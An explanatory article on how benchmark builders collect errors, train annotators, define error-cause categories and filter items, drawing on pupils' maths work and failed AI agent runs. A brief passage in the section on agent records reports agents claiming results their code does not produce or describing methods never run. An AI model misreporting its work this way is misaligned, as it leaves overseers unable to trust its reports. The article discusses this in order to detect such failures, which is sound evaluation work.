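# Building error-cause labels for AI benchmarks: training annotators, revising guidelines and filtering items

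## What an error-cause label is, and how one benchmark got its labels

An error-cause label is a judgement of why an answer or a piece of work is wrong. It can be a category from a fixed list, such as "calculation error", a short explanation, or both. Researchers attach these labels to collections of mistakes, such as pupils' wrong answers in mathematics or failed runs of AI systems. They use many of these collections as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases for scoring and comparing models. Each case is called an item, and whoever assigns the label is called an annotator.

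The idea is older than language models. *MalruleLib* (2026), which presents a library of faulty mathematical procedures that a computer can run, traces it to Brown and Burton's 1978 work on a system called BUGGY. They treated a pupil's wrong answers as the output of a consistent but faulty procedure, and diagnosis meant finding that procedure.

### One wrong answer, several causes

Suppose a teacher asks for the perimeter of a rectangle that measures 6 cm by 4 cm, and a pupil writes 24. Anyone with an answer key can see that this is wrong, because the perimeter is 20 cm. If the pupil's scratch paper also shows the line 6 × 4 = 24, an annotator can see that the pupil multiplied two sides instead of adding all four. The annotator still doesn't know why the pupil multiplied.

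A pupil who gives 24 as the perimeter of a 6-by-4 rectangle may have misread "perimeter" as "area" in haste, may believe that multiplying length by width gives the perimeter, or may know the difference and have used the wrong formula out of habit. Without the scratch paper, we can't rule out that the pupil added the sides but counted one short side too many (6 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 4), and never thought about area. Kiddle, in *Some Thoughts on Teaching About Area*, lists confusion between area and perimeter among the most frequent problems secondary pupils have with area, and suspects that textbooks contribute to it by introducing the two quantities on consecutive pages with the same diagrams.

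Evidence can favour one cause over another. If the pupil wrote "area = 24 cm²", a misreading of the question looks likely. If the pupil wrote "P = l × w", a misunderstanding of the concept is more likely. Three correct perimeters elsewhere on the sheet would suggest a slip. Such evidence doesn't prove the cause, so an error-cause label is always an inference, and its reliability depends on the evidence.

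Other benchmarks test the simpler judgements of whether an answer is wrong and which step is wrong. *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (2025) tests whether models can detect, locate and correct errors in handwritten solutions. A model that is good at detecting errors may not be good at diagnosing their causes. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on both tasks. Mistral-7B was the best of the five at telling wrong answers from right ones in a mixed set, with an F1 of 0.492 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms). But it was the worst at picking the pupil's misconception from a list of 55, with at most 25.5% correct. Qwen3.5-9B was the best at that task, with 54.5% correct, but only third at detection. Five models and two different datasets give only weak support for a general rule, but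 the result is what one would expect if detection and diagnosis require different evidence.

An annotator can infer very little from a written answer alone, according to Clements (1980), who called such inferences "little more than guesswork" in *Analyzing Children's Errors on Written Mathematical Tasks*. In one of Clements's examples, a child has to give the time 115 minutes before 1.00 p.m. and writes 11.55. The child may have turned 115 minutes into 1 hour 55, gone back the hour to 12.00, seen that 55 minutes were left over, and concluded that the time must be 11.55, but many other routes to that answer are possible.

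Clements's remedy was to interview the pupil, using a procedure devised by Newman. The pupil tries the question again, then reads it aloud, explains what it asks, explains how to find the answer, works it through while talking, and writes the answer down. The first stage at which the pupil fails is taken as the cause of the error. Newman's 1976 study covered 3,002 errors by 124 low-achieving sixth-graders in Melbourne, and the interviews took almost 250 hours. Even so, a quarter of the errors were put down to "carelessness or motivation", and Clements remarked that calling an error careless is "just another way of saying we don't know why" the pupil went wrong. People who build benchmarks from stored schoolwork usually can't interview the pupils and have only the written work.

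Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, put the difficulty in mathematical form. Their example is a pupil who works out (−2)² and writes −4. The pupil may have squared the 2 and then put the minus sign in front, or may have multiplied the base by the exponent, (−2) × 2. A pupil who knows the rule may also simply have slipped. Let π_k be the probability of cause k, given the problem and the answer. Then anyone who has only the problem and the answer to go on will mislabel such a case with probability at least

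1 − max π_k,

that is, one minus the probability of the likeliest cause. If, say, each misconception had a probability of 45% and a slip 10%, the best possible annotator would be wrong 55% of the time. Thinking harder doesn't lower this floor. Xu and Yu make the point about language models, whose step-by-step reasoning adds no facts about the pupil, but the arithmetic binds a teacher just as tightly. New evidence can lower it: a line of working, or the pupil's answer to (−3)², where the two faulty rules give −9 and −6.

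Nobody has a good count of how often real pupils reach the same wrong answer by different routes. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a rough indication for word problems in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*. They had a model write 12 flawed solutions for each wrong answer, all ending in that answer. Other models then removed solutions that looked unrealistic, did not really lead to the answer, or repeated the same misconception. Of the 1,848 questions with at least one surviving solution, 52.6% kept two or more. Because models both wrote and judged the solutions, the figure reflects routes pupils could take and does not measure how many pupils take them.

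They also found that the judging model gave its top score for realism to 67.3% of the solutions, but when a second model continued each solution from just before its last line, it reached the intended wrong answer only 42.9% of the time. The second model's own errors probably account for some of that gap, since it scored only 70.2% in its own test. Still, an explanation can sound like a typical pupil's mistake and not lead to the wrong answer it is meant to explain, and annotators can check for this.

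### What the labels are for

Error-cause labels have two main uses. One is to test whether models can diagnose pupils' errors, as an automated tutor or marking assistant would have to. The annotators' final labels serve as reference labels, and a model scores by matching them. The models tested are often multimodal language models, which take images, such as photographs of handwriting, as well as text. In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues followed 11 such models for a year on questions about real pupils' handwritten and drawn answers, and found them weakest on the questions about pupils' errors.

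The other use of these labels is to describe why models themselves fail. Much of this work is about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), experts read complete records of agents' attempts at research tasks, including the code and final reports. They noted any failures they saw and built their categories from those notes. Three experts then separately labelled a sample of 50 from 800 attempts.

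The distinction between the faulty step and its cause also applies to agents. *AgentAtlas* (2026) describes an earlier method, AgentRx, that locates the first step from which a failed run could no longer recover and also provides nine categories of failure. These include misreading a tool's output and failing to respond properly to an earlier mistake. Knowing the step doesn't determine which category applies. The causes are inferences here too, and *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) accounts for this by having a model write up each failed task, with instructions to separate confirmed errors from uncertain or inferred causes and to cite a file for every claim.

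### How ScratchMath got its labels

*Can MLLMs Read Students' Minds?* (Song, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) describes the making of ScratchMath, a benchmark of Chinese pupils' handwritten mathematics. Each item contains the problem, the correct answer, a worked solution, the pupil's wrong answer, and an image of the pupil's scratch paper. A model must use these to do two tasks. In *error cause explanation*, it writes the specific reason for the error in its own words. In *error cause classification*, it assigns the error to one of seven categories.

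One item gives the dimensions of a brick (20 × 11 × 6 cm) and its density (1.5 grams per cubic centimetre) and asks for the weight in kilograms. The correct answer is 1.98, and the pupil wrote 1980. The reference explanation is that the pupil answered in grams without converting, and the reference category is problem comprehension error.

Another item drew two very different explanations of the same wrong answer. Pupils were told that Xiaoming did 35 calculations in 4 minutes and had to work out roughly how many minutes each one took. The correct answer is 0.11, but one pupil wrote 8.75. One model's explanation was that the pupil had misplaced a decimal point, got 11, and then reached 8.75 through some further confusion. The teachers' explanation was that the pupil had divided 35 by 4 instead of 4 by 35, which gives exactly 8.75.

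The seven categories came from repeated expert review and from using educational theory to analyze a much larger body of educational data. The items in the finished benchmark are distributed among them as follows.

| Category | Primary school (grades 1–6) | Middle school (grades 7–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem comprehension error | 499 | 20 |
| Calculation error | 453 | 113 |
| Conceptual knowledge error | 174 | 45 |
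| Procedural error | 118 | 17 |
| Transcription error | 95 | 29 |
| Logical reasoning error | 73 | 2 |
| Attention and detail error | 67 | 15 |
| Total | 1,479 | 241 |

The labels' original names are in Chinese, and the English translations vary. On the project page, Song and colleagues use "problem-solving strategy error" for "procedural error" and "knowledge gap error" for "conceptual knowledge error".

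The researchers started with about 1.1 million entries from an online education platform, where pupils did exercises set by their teachers. They removed personal information and used text-recognition software and a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to screen out illegible or blurred scratch paper. They also removed entries with an incomplete question or a missing answer, and questions that themselves contained images. When several pupils had given the same answer to the same question, they kept one. About 3,400 questions remained.

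GPT-4o then drafted an explanation and a category for every question, a step called pre-annotation. Human annotators revised or confirmed each draft.

The annotators were five mathematics teachers in Beijing, each with more than three years' experience. The researchers paid them at least 60 yuan an hour. Three worked on the primary-school questions and two on the middle-school ones. Their training covered how to check and revise the model's drafts, with example images to illustrate the rules.

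The teachers then did trial labelling on a standard set of 30 questions. After each session, the teachers and researchers discussed doubtful points and refined the guideline, the written instructions that annotators follow. They repeated this until agreement between the teachers on the 30 questions passed 90%. The team settled the final procedure in two meetings, and the teachers labelled all 3,400 questions within one month.

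The researchers first removed items whose scratch paper the teachers had flagged as poor, then those whose cause or category still could not be determined. This left 1,720 items, about half of those the teachers had labelled.

Song and colleagues tested 16 models on the finished benchmark. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged 57.2% over the two tasks, compared with 83.9% for human experts. They also put error-cause labels to their other use, sorting 100 of o4-mini's failed explanations by what had gone wrong. In 36 the model had misread the image, usually because of unclear handwriting. In 17 it had reconstructed the pupil's reasoning incorrectly, in 16 it had invented something, and in 15 it had misunderstood the format. The remaining 16 were not clearly o4-mini's fault, because the model that marked the explanations had made a mistake in ten and the reference answer was wrong in six.

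### Why agreement counts as evidence

The 90% threshold in the trials applied to agreement between the teachers, not to their accuracy. Using agreement as a substitute is standard practice because nobody can look up the true cause of a pupil's error. The teachers' labels will become the answer key, so there is no earlier one to check them against.

Researchers can check whether the labelling is repeatable by having several people label the same items separately, using the same written guideline. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) explains the reasoning. If the annotators often disagree, their labels can't all be correct, and users can't tell which to trust. If they mostly agree, they seem to understand the guideline the same way, and another annotator who followed it would probably choose similar labels. They must work separately because people who discuss an item can agree on it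 even when the guideline is unclear.

Agreement is therefore necessary for good labels but not sufficient. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compare annotators to witnesses. When witnesses contradict each other, it is hard to know what happened, but two witnesses with the same prejudice can agree and both be wrong. Similarly, two teachers who always attribute the answer 24 to a misread question would agree every time, even when the pupil thinks a perimeter is length times width.

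## Collecting errors whose causes can be judged

The way errors are collected limits what annotators can know about their causes. Two teachers who see only the wrong answer 24 can't settle a disagreement about what caused it. A photograph of the pupil's working might show 6 × 4 = 24, while a database of answers gives only the number. If a researcher planted the error in a correct solution, the annotator can look up what was changed, but no pupil made that mistake. In general, errors whose causes are more certain are less closely connected to the work of real pupils.

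### Real handwritten working

In stored schoolwork, the best evidence of an error's cause is usually the pupil's own working. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Students' Cognitive Skills*, used such working to build MathCog, a benchmark of Korean pupils' handwritten answers to problems from grades 7 to 9. They left out topics with fewer than 50 responses rather than add invented ones, which might have biased their results. This left 796 responses to 137 problems, before they dropped the topics on which teachers often disagreed.

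The teachers who annotated MathCog judged pupils' skills rather than the causes of errors, but they faced the same shortage of evidence, because pupils often skip steps. In one problem, pupils had to find the upper side of a trapezium with a lower side of 8 cm, a height of 4 cm and an area of at least 28 cm². The teachers found clear evidence that one pupil remembered the area formula. From the same working, they also judged that the pupil had calculated the terms wrongly, but they marked the evidence for that as vague.

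*DrawEduMath* (Baral, Lucy and colleagues, 2025) contains American pupils' answers to 188 problems, from grade 2 to high school. The researchers randomly sampled 15 images for each problem from about 60,000 supplied by the learning platform ASSISTments. Teachers described each image and answered questions about it, including what errors the pupil had made. For one problem, pupils had to draw and shade fraction strips to show four thirds. A teacher wrote of one drawing that the pupil had labelled the parts 1/4 and not shaded them, and of another that the pupil had represented the problem with 1/2. These answers describe what is wrong with each drawing but don't explain why the pupil drew it that way. The first pupil may have cut the strip into four because the numerator was 4, or may not have known what a third is. Benchmark builders who want to label causes therefore have to ask annotators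 for them, even when the pupil's working is visible.

Annotators also have to read the pupil's working correctly. Song and colleagues point out that a handwritten "1" can look like the letter "l" or a vertical bar, and an annotator who misreads a symbol may diagnose an error the pupil never made. Lucy and colleagues had 336 of the DrawEduMath responses redrawn on a clean digital canvas. The person redrawing them had to interpret what each pupil meant, and used the teachers' descriptions when a drawing was ambiguous.

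Asking pupils to explain their answers in writing also provides more evidence. Rittle-Johnson, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Math Misconceptions*, assembled more than 52,000 such explanations, which experts scored for misconceptions and other errors. Written explanations take far less effort to collect than Clements's interviews, but nobody can ask a follow-up question, and a pupil may explain an answer differently from how they reached it. The collection also covers only 15 questions.

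### Real wrong answers without the working

Many educational platforms store pupils' answers but not their working. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built ErrorRadar, a benchmark of 2,500 items, from such answers. They started with an educational organisation's bank of over a million entries and picked out about 180,000 problems that had a single image. They then filtered these for wide applicability and clear wording. For each remaining problem, they took pupils' most common wrong answer.

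Annotators received the question and its image, the wrong answer, the correct answer, and an expert analysis of how to solve the problem. They wrote steps that would lead to the wrong answer, marked where the reasoning went wrong, and chose one of five error categories. The solutions average 7.6 steps. In a table comparing ErrorRadar with other ways of using models as judges, Yan and colleagues list ErrorRadar's input as "real student incorrect step-by-step solutions", but only the final answers came from students.

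Who wrote a solution matters little when a model has to find the first wrong step in it, as long as the annotators marked the right step. But when we test whether the model can tell why a pupil went wrong, the reference label is only as good as the annotator's guess about the missing steps.

Another difficulty with taking the most frequent wrong answer is that many pupils gave it, and they may have had different reasons. Suppose 60 pupils gave 24 as the perimeter of the 6-by-4 rectangle, 40 of them because they multiplied the sides and 20 because they counted one short side too many or made some other slip in adding. No single label is right for all 60, and no individual pupil's working could settle which label to use. The most frequent wrong answer is still a sensible choice for studying shared misunderstandings, because random slips tend to scatter over many different answers, but choosing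 it leaves rarer causes out of the benchmark.

ErrorRadar's instructions illustrate the problem with the example of a pupil who calculates a rectangle's area when the question asks for its perimeter. One annotator blames a lack of knowledge and another a misreading of the question. The instructions tell them to check whether the pupil's work shows an understanding of perimeter and, if they still disagree, to consult an expert, who may look at the pupil's previous responses. This is good advice, but the annotators' materials included no pupil's work, so nobody could follow it unless the expert had access to other records.

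Question writers can make a bare answer more informative by designing each wrong option to target a particular misconception, as the education company Eedi does in its multiple-choice questions. For the rectangle, 24 could be the option for pupils who multiply the sides, and 10 the option for those who add only two of them. Eedi's *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* claims only that a wrong choice "suggests" the misconception, which is rightly cautious, since a pupil can also guess.

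### Errors inserted on purpose

Researchers can be surer of what went wrong in a solution if they start with a correct one and introduce the error themselves. *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* uses this method to build its benchmark, FERMAT. The researchers collected about 850 solved problems from textbooks and competitive exams, had GPT-4o transcribe them, and checked the transcriptions. They kept 609 problems for grades 7 to 12.

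Next they drew up a list of error types and chose the ones that suited each area of mathematics. For every problem and error type, they gave GPT-4o the question, the correct solution, instructions for making the error and three examples. It returned a faulty solution and an explanation of the change. Finally, 43 people copied the faulty solutions by hand, on different kinds of paper and in different inks, and photographed them with their phones. This produced 2,244 handwritten solutions.

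When asked to insert a particular error, GPT-4o sometimes made a different one, changed something irrelevant, gave reasoning that didn't match the change, or left the answer as it was. The researchers therefore checked every faulty solution before it was copied and every photograph afterwards.

FERMAT also separates real errors from harmless changes, such as writing "16.0 cm" for "16 cm" or renaming a variable. It contains 340 solutions with harmless changes, which a model should accept. These are useful because a benchmark containing only errors can't show whether a model raises false alarms. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of faulty reasoning about images, lets models answer "No Error", but that answer is never correct because the current release contains only faulty reasoning. The paper therefore calls this part of the benchmark a stress test.

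People still need to check inserted errors, even when a careful procedure produced them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a hand check of 40 errors inserted into research papers by a procedure that already included validation and verification. The researchers judged 33 to be valid, 5 to be ambiguous, and 2 not to be errors at all. With so few cases, the true share of valid errors could plausibly be anywhere between about two-thirds and nine-tenths. The share may also differ for schoolwork, which may be easier or harder to damage convincingly than research papers.

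Even a valid insertion doesn't give us a cause in the full sense. One of FERMAT's error types, misuse of a formula, includes replacing πr² with 2πr for the area of a circle. A pupil who did this might have misremembered the formula or read "area" as "circumference". The builders know for certain what change they made, and they know they asked for a misused formula. But GPT-4o made the error on request, so neither confusion caused it, and someone looking at the finished page couldn't tell which one it was meant to represent.

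Inserted errors may also differ from the errors pupils make. FERMAT has 611 computational errors and 609 conceptual ones, but those numbers reflect which error types its builders applied and to how many problems, not how often pupils make each kind. The copyists weren't trying to solve the problems, so their pages probably lack the crossings-out and abandoned attempts that help a teacher follow a pupil's thinking. *Mycelium* (2026), which compares benchmarks of hallucinations (model outputs that the available evidence doesn't support), similarly warns that performance on synthetic errors doesn't necessarily carry over to errors that models make naturally.

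### Wrong reasoning written by a model

A researcher can also have a model write a wrong solution from scratch instead of damaging a correct one. *EduDiag*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, contains about 8,000 chains of faulty reasoning produced this way, on common sense, science and mathematics. The tested models must reconstruct the faulty reasoning behind a wrong answer and write corrective feedback.

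The builders gave a model each question with its correct answer and reasoning, and asked for five incorrect reasoning chains, one for each of ErrorRadar's five error types. Human annotators then selected among these chains, checking for accurate logic, representative errors and variety. Where samples were very similar, they kept the one or two most representative.

On 100 samples, the annotators' average pairwise kappa was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators largely agreed on which chains to keep, but this doesn't show whether pupils reason that way, and the annotators had no pupils' working to compare the chains with.

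The error in one of the geometry items could have more than one cause. The correct area is 55/4 cm² and the wrong answer is 35/4. In the reference chain, the imaginary pupil adds 3/2 and 4, gets 7/2 instead of 11/2, and carries the mistake through to the end. The accompanying feedback is to double-check the arithmetic. But a pupil would also get 7/2 by adding the 4 to the numerator, and a pupil who thinks that is how to add fractions wouldn't find the mistake by double-checking.

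The design also requires the model to make one error of each type on every question, so it has to invent a misreading of the image, for example, even where the image is hard to misread. The reference chain for a question about trade balances ends with "Therefore, the incorrect answer is" and the figures, wording that no pupil would use.

Builders can test whether a model-written explanation of a wrong answer leads to that answer. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) generates examples by requiring that the misconception lead to the wrong answer and that the wrong answer point back to the misconception. A check like this should catch many explanations that don't lead to the answer, a fault Ikram and colleagues found to be common even among explanations that sounded realistic. It can't show which of two misconceptions caused an error when both fit the answer.

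Asking the model for more variety doesn't solve the problem either. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compares model-written programming errors with those of real students. On problems that students found harder, the models produced more varied errors, but their code was less like the students'. Model-written errors are therefore better suited to training models, or to trying out an annotation procedure cheaply, than to estimating how well a model would diagnose real students' errors.

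### Records of AI agents

AI agents leave a much fuller record than pupils do. A transcript lists the agent's messages and every command it gave, and the files it produced are often still available. But the mistakes in it aren't labelled. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studied 1,794 runs by coding agents, totalling more than 63,000 steps, and found that the logs didn't explicitly show when a chain of errors began or what caused it, so people had to work that out from the run as a whole.

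An agent's own report is a poor guide to what it did. As *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* explains, an agent may claim a result that its code doesn't produce, or describe a method that it never ran. An annotator can detect this only by comparing the report with the code, the logs and the data files. Even the transcript may not reveal the error. If an agent reports an accuracy of 91%, the transcript might show that its script printed that number, but the annotator has to open the script to discover that it tested the model on its training data.

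The same researchers compared two automated annotators with human experts on 50 runs. The first received only the transcript and judged it in a single call, reaching a kappa of 0.53 with the experts. The second could open all the files and execute code, and it reached 0.75. It also found 80.7% of the failures the experts had marked, compared with 63.5% for the first. This improvement can't be attributed to file access alone, because the second annotator also followed a structured rubric and had to support every finding with evidence, and an automatic checker sent weak analyses back. But an annotator with a rubric and no file access would probably still miss evidence that appears only in the files.

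In *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, annotators had the task specification, a correct solution, and access to the environment in which the agent had worked, so that they could check ambiguous cases. They started from the failing test and identified the step that had produced the error, then the earlier decision that had led to that step. They continued backward until they found no earlier error, or until the cause was unrelated to the agent's earlier decisions. Two annotators working separately on a random 15% of the runs reached a kappa of 0.73 on which step was critical. Anyone planning to collect agents' failures should save the environment along with the files, because annotators need it to trace errors back to their causes.

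### Screening before annotation

Even a skilled annotator can't label some entries, such as illegible images, and removing these first saves time. Song and colleagues screened for illegible images automatically before their teachers saw any, though the teachers still found more. For DrawEduMath, Baral and colleagues relied on teachers to flag images that were too blurred. Teachers annotated 2,376 images, of which 2,030 remained after the removal of blurred images and a second privacy check, so about one in seven was discarded after people had already spent time on it.

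Filters can also distort a collection. Pupils on ASSISTments can either draw on a screen or photograph their paper, and a filter for blur will mostly remove photographs. If pupils who work on paper make different errors, the benchmark will under-represent those errors. Builders should at least record how many entries each filter removed and from which group. Restricting question types has a similar effect. ScratchMath excluded questions that contained images, to make recognition easier, so it can't include errors caused by misreading a printed diagram. ErrorRadar kept only questions with an image.

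Entries with missing answers or incomplete questions are easier to deal with, and Song and colleagues deleted them. For agents, the equivalents are empty logs and runs that failed because of the surrounding infrastructure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded both before annotation, but removed a run with a connection timeout only if the timeout was the sole cause of failure. This condition matters because if a tool returns an error message and the agent ignores it, the agent's response is what annotators should be judging.

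Song and colleagues removed duplicates by keeping one pupil's work for each distinct answer to a question. This prevents a common mistake from filling the benchmark, but it also discards work from pupils who reached the same answer by different routes. If one pupil wrote 6 × 4 = 24 and another wrote 6 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 24, only one would remain, although the pair would have been a particularly good test of diagnosis. It would be better to remove an entry only when both the answer and the working match another's. DrawEduMath's random sampling keeps repeated answers and so roughly preserves how common each one is.

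Platforms sometimes count a correct answer as wrong because of how the pupil typed it. Where this produced the most frequent "wrong" answer to a problem, ErrorRadar used the next most frequent one instead. Such answers can otherwise enter a benchmark as errors. In one ScratchMath item, the pupil gave the solutions of an equation as "2 and 7", and the item was included as an error because the answer key has "2 or 7". The two numbers are the same, but the reference explanation calls the answer a formatting error and then adds a mathematical one. Some benchmark builders may want to include mistakes of form, as FERMAT did when it counted a fraction given in place of a requested decimal. They should decide this before annotation starts, or teachers will look for misconceptions in answers that differ from the key only in wording.

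Finally, builders must remove personal data, including any in photographs. For DrawEduMath, research assistants cropped each image to the mathematics and covered anything identifying, including pupils' hands, with dark rectangles. Teachers then flagged anything the assistants had missed. It makes sense to remove personal data before sending images to an outside company's model for screening. Cropping needs care because a calculation in the margin may be the only evidence of why the pupil went wrong.

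| Source of the errors | Evidence about the cause | Main threat | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real handwritten working | The steps and drawings the pupil put on paper | Skipped steps, and handwriting that annotators misread | Testing whether models can diagnose real pupils' errors |
| Real wrong answers, with steps written by annotators | The final answer and how often pupils gave it | Annotators write a route that pupils didn't take | Testing whether models can find errors in written solutions to problems that pupils often get wrong |
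| Errors inserted on purpose | An exact record of the change | Changes that fail, do no harm, or don't resemble pupils' errors | Controlled tests of finding and correcting errors |
| Wrong reasoning written by a model and selected by people | The full chain and the error type requested | Convincing reasoning that no pupil uses | Training models and trying out annotation procedures |
| Records of AI agents | The transcript, code, logs and data files, and ideally the working environment | Missing files, and infrastructure faults blamed on the agent | Describing why agents fail |

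## Defining the categories and the rules between them

After collecting errors, a builder must write the category set, which lists the causes annotators can choose from, and the rules for using it. Two careful teams can label the same error differently. For ErrorRadar, Yan and colleagues count mistakes in converting units as calculation errors, so an annotator using their definitions might well label it a calculation error when the pupil gives a brick's weight in grams instead of kilograms. In ScratchMath, the same mistake is labeled a problem comprehension error. Neither team is wrong, but a model can match the reference labels only if it separates the categories the way the annotators did.

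### Where the categories come from

Some builders start from a theory of learning. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) adapts a list of seven types of student error that Zehetmeier and colleagues developed for programming courses and organised around Bloom's revised taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering to creating. The paper keeps five types: slips, knowledge gaps, misconceptions, wrong choices of method, and "structural blindness", a failure to distinguish the parts of a problem and see how they interact. It drops "quality gap" and "lack of innovation" because these describe correct answers that could be better.

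A theory can supply causes that a small sample misses, but its distinctions may be hard to apply. For example, this list classes a missing definition as a knowledge gap and an absent concept as a misconception, but a pupil who has never learned what a perimeter is lacks both the definition and the concept, so both labels fit.

Other builders read real errors first and form categories from their notes. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends this for agents' failures, following a method by Orosz and Husain. A reviewer reads about a hundred complete records, including apparent successes that nobody verified, takes open-ended notes, and then groups the notes into roughly five to ten themes. Jarmak admits that no controlled test supports the method and that the figure of a hundred is "an unmeasured protocol choice". The argument for the method is that people who start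 from a ready-made list tend to count whatever is easy to count. But Jarmak's own first list omitted failures that turned out to dominate the project's records. Published lists covered related failures, so consulting them is also useful.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) did both in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. They drew up a first list of categories from 397 failures described in research papers, then applied it to 1,196 failures reported on GitHub. Failures of outside tools made up 2.8% of the cases from papers and 26.3% of those from GitHub, while planning failures made up 8.1% and 0.7%. Badly formatted input caused 65 of the GitHub failures and none of those in the papers. Some of this difference reflects what people choose to report, but a list based on the papers alone would have fitted the GitHub cases poorly. For schoolwork, the equivalent is to try a list from the teaching literature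 on a few hundred real pages before training any annotators.

Comparing the category names on two lists is a poor way to find out which real cases each list covers. Li and colleagues matched their categories against MAST, an earlier list of 14 ways in which teams of agents fail. For 50 randomly chosen GitHub failures, this matching implied that MAST had no category for 33. When they inspected the same failures one by one, they judged that it had no category for 39, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50.

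### Merging, splitting and freezing

Li and colleagues also set tests for changing the list, and these carry over well to schoolwork. They merged labels that referred to the same mechanism, and split a label when similar-looking failures differed in their cause, the evidence that revealed them or their remedy. They kept a category only if it helped with diagnosis or repair in a way that the existing ones didn't. During the GitHub stage, they added a category only when several cases shared a mechanism that the list didn't cover. After every change, they reviewed the cases they had already labelled.

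By these tests, "arithmetic slip" and "computation mistake" should merge. A pupil can wrongly get 24 for the perimeter of a 6-by-4 rectangle either by multiplying the sides or by adding an extra side of 4. These two errors should stay in separate categories because they produce different working and call for different teaching. But a single pupil who added an extra side wouldn't justify a new category.

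Li and colleagues froze the list of categories when a full pass through the cases turned up no recurring failures that lacked a category. Builders need to do this before formal labelling, because if they narrow "knowledge error" halfway through, items labelled before and after the change will follow different definitions. Jarmak points out that revising a definition also invalidates any earlier measurement of agreement on that category.

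*Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025) objects to fixed lists, arguing that categories drawn from human observation can't capture the varied and changing errors of language models. The objection applies less to pupils, who make long-standing errors such as confusing area with perimeter. A benchmark that scores models on choosing a category also has to fix the choices. Builders can still number each version of the list, record the cases that don't fit, and revise the list and the affected labels together for the next release.

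### How ErrorRadar arrived at five categories

| ErrorRadar category | Definition, shortened | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Visual perception error | The pupil fails to read the information in an image or diagram accurately | 395 |
| Calculation error | The pupil makes a mistake in arithmetic, unit conversion or signs | 912 |
| Reasoning error | The pupil applies logical relationships wrongly or draws a wrong conclusion | 951 |
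| Knowledge error | The pupil has an incomplete or incorrect understanding of the relevant knowledge | 119 |
| Misinterpretation of the question | The pupil misunderstands what the question requires | 123 |

Yan and colleagues developed these categories in six stages. Researchers and educators first met and agreed that the list had to cover errors in reading images and make sense in a classroom. The researchers then surveyed existing benchmarks and found that these dealt poorly with misread diagrams. Next, the educators gathered the views of teachers and pupils through focus groups, surveys and interviews. Teachers named calculation and reasoning errors as the main obstacles, while pupils often mentioned misreading images and misunderstanding questions. Participants also stressed the need to separate faulty reasoning from missing knowledge.

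In the fourth stage, the two teams narrowed "reasoning error" to the improper use of logic, so it no longer covered gaps in factual knowledge. They also sharpened the definition of visual errors and improved the examples. An outside educational organisation then reviewed the list and suggested naming units and signs under calculation, which is why that category includes unit conversion.

In the last stage, the annotators tried out the categories in a mock annotation. They reported that the line between reasoning and knowledge errors was still unclear, and the team added examples and decision rules to the guideline. Teachers and pupils had asked for this distinction, two teams had rewritten it and an outside organisation had approved it, but the problem surfaced only when people had to apply it. A mock annotation takes little effort, and ErrorRadar's history suggests holding one much earlier,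 before the rounds of expert review.

The line between reasoning and knowledge errors matters because ErrorRadar has eight times as many reasoning errors as knowledge errors. If annotators had labeled one in eight of those reasoning errors as knowledge errors instead, they would have doubled the size of the knowledge category, on which human experts later scored worst.

Suppose a pupil concludes that a shape is a square because it has four equal sides. The pupil may believe that this is what "square" means, or may know that a square also needs right angles but have jumped to the conclusion. A usable rule would be to label the mistake a knowledge error if the pupil wrote or used a false fact, definition or formula, and a reasoning error if every stated fact is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. If the pupil wrote only "equal sides, so square", annotators can't use this rule to choose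 a label, because they don't know which definition the pupil had in mind.

### Two borderline cases

Yan and colleagues describe two cases on which annotators might disagree. In one, a pupil asked to find the highest value in a bar chart picks the wrong bar. One annotator calls this a visual perception error and another calls it a reasoning error. Yan and colleagues advise choosing visual perception if the pupil misunderstood the chart's format, and reasoning if the pupil read the chart correctly but failed to compare the values.

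This advice is hard to apply. Not knowing how a bar chart works sounds more like a knowledge error. The accompanying illustration is of a pupil who takes height to stand for quantity but misjudges it, and that pupil has understood the format perfectly well. It would be better to ask what the pupil read from the chart. Say the bars show 42 apples, 45 pears and 39 plums, and the pupil answers "apples". The rule could then be:

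- If the pupil wrote down a value that differs from the chart, choose visual perception error.
- If the values are right and the pupil still picked a smaller one, choose reasoning error.
- If the pupil wrote only the answer, choose "cannot be determined".

The other case is the pupil who gives a rectangle's area for its perimeter, where annotators have to check whether the work shows an understanding of perimeter. That is the right question, but they also need to know what on the page would count as understanding or as a gap in knowledge:

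- If the pupil labelled the result as an area, or found a perimeter correctly elsewhere on the sheet, choose misinterpretation of the question.
- If the pupil wrote a false statement about perimeter, such as "P = l × w", or multiplied the sides in every perimeter question, choose knowledge error.
- If there is evidence for both, give more weight to the working for this question.
- If the working shows only 6 × 4 = 24, choose "cannot be determined".

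Annotators can follow these rules consistently and still assign the wrong cause. For example, a pupil who writes "area = 24" may think that "area" and "perimeter" mean the same thing. Annotators must also apply the rules only to what the pupil wrote. An annotator who has to supply missing steps, as ErrorRadar's annotators did, will naturally write a misreading into them if they suspect one.

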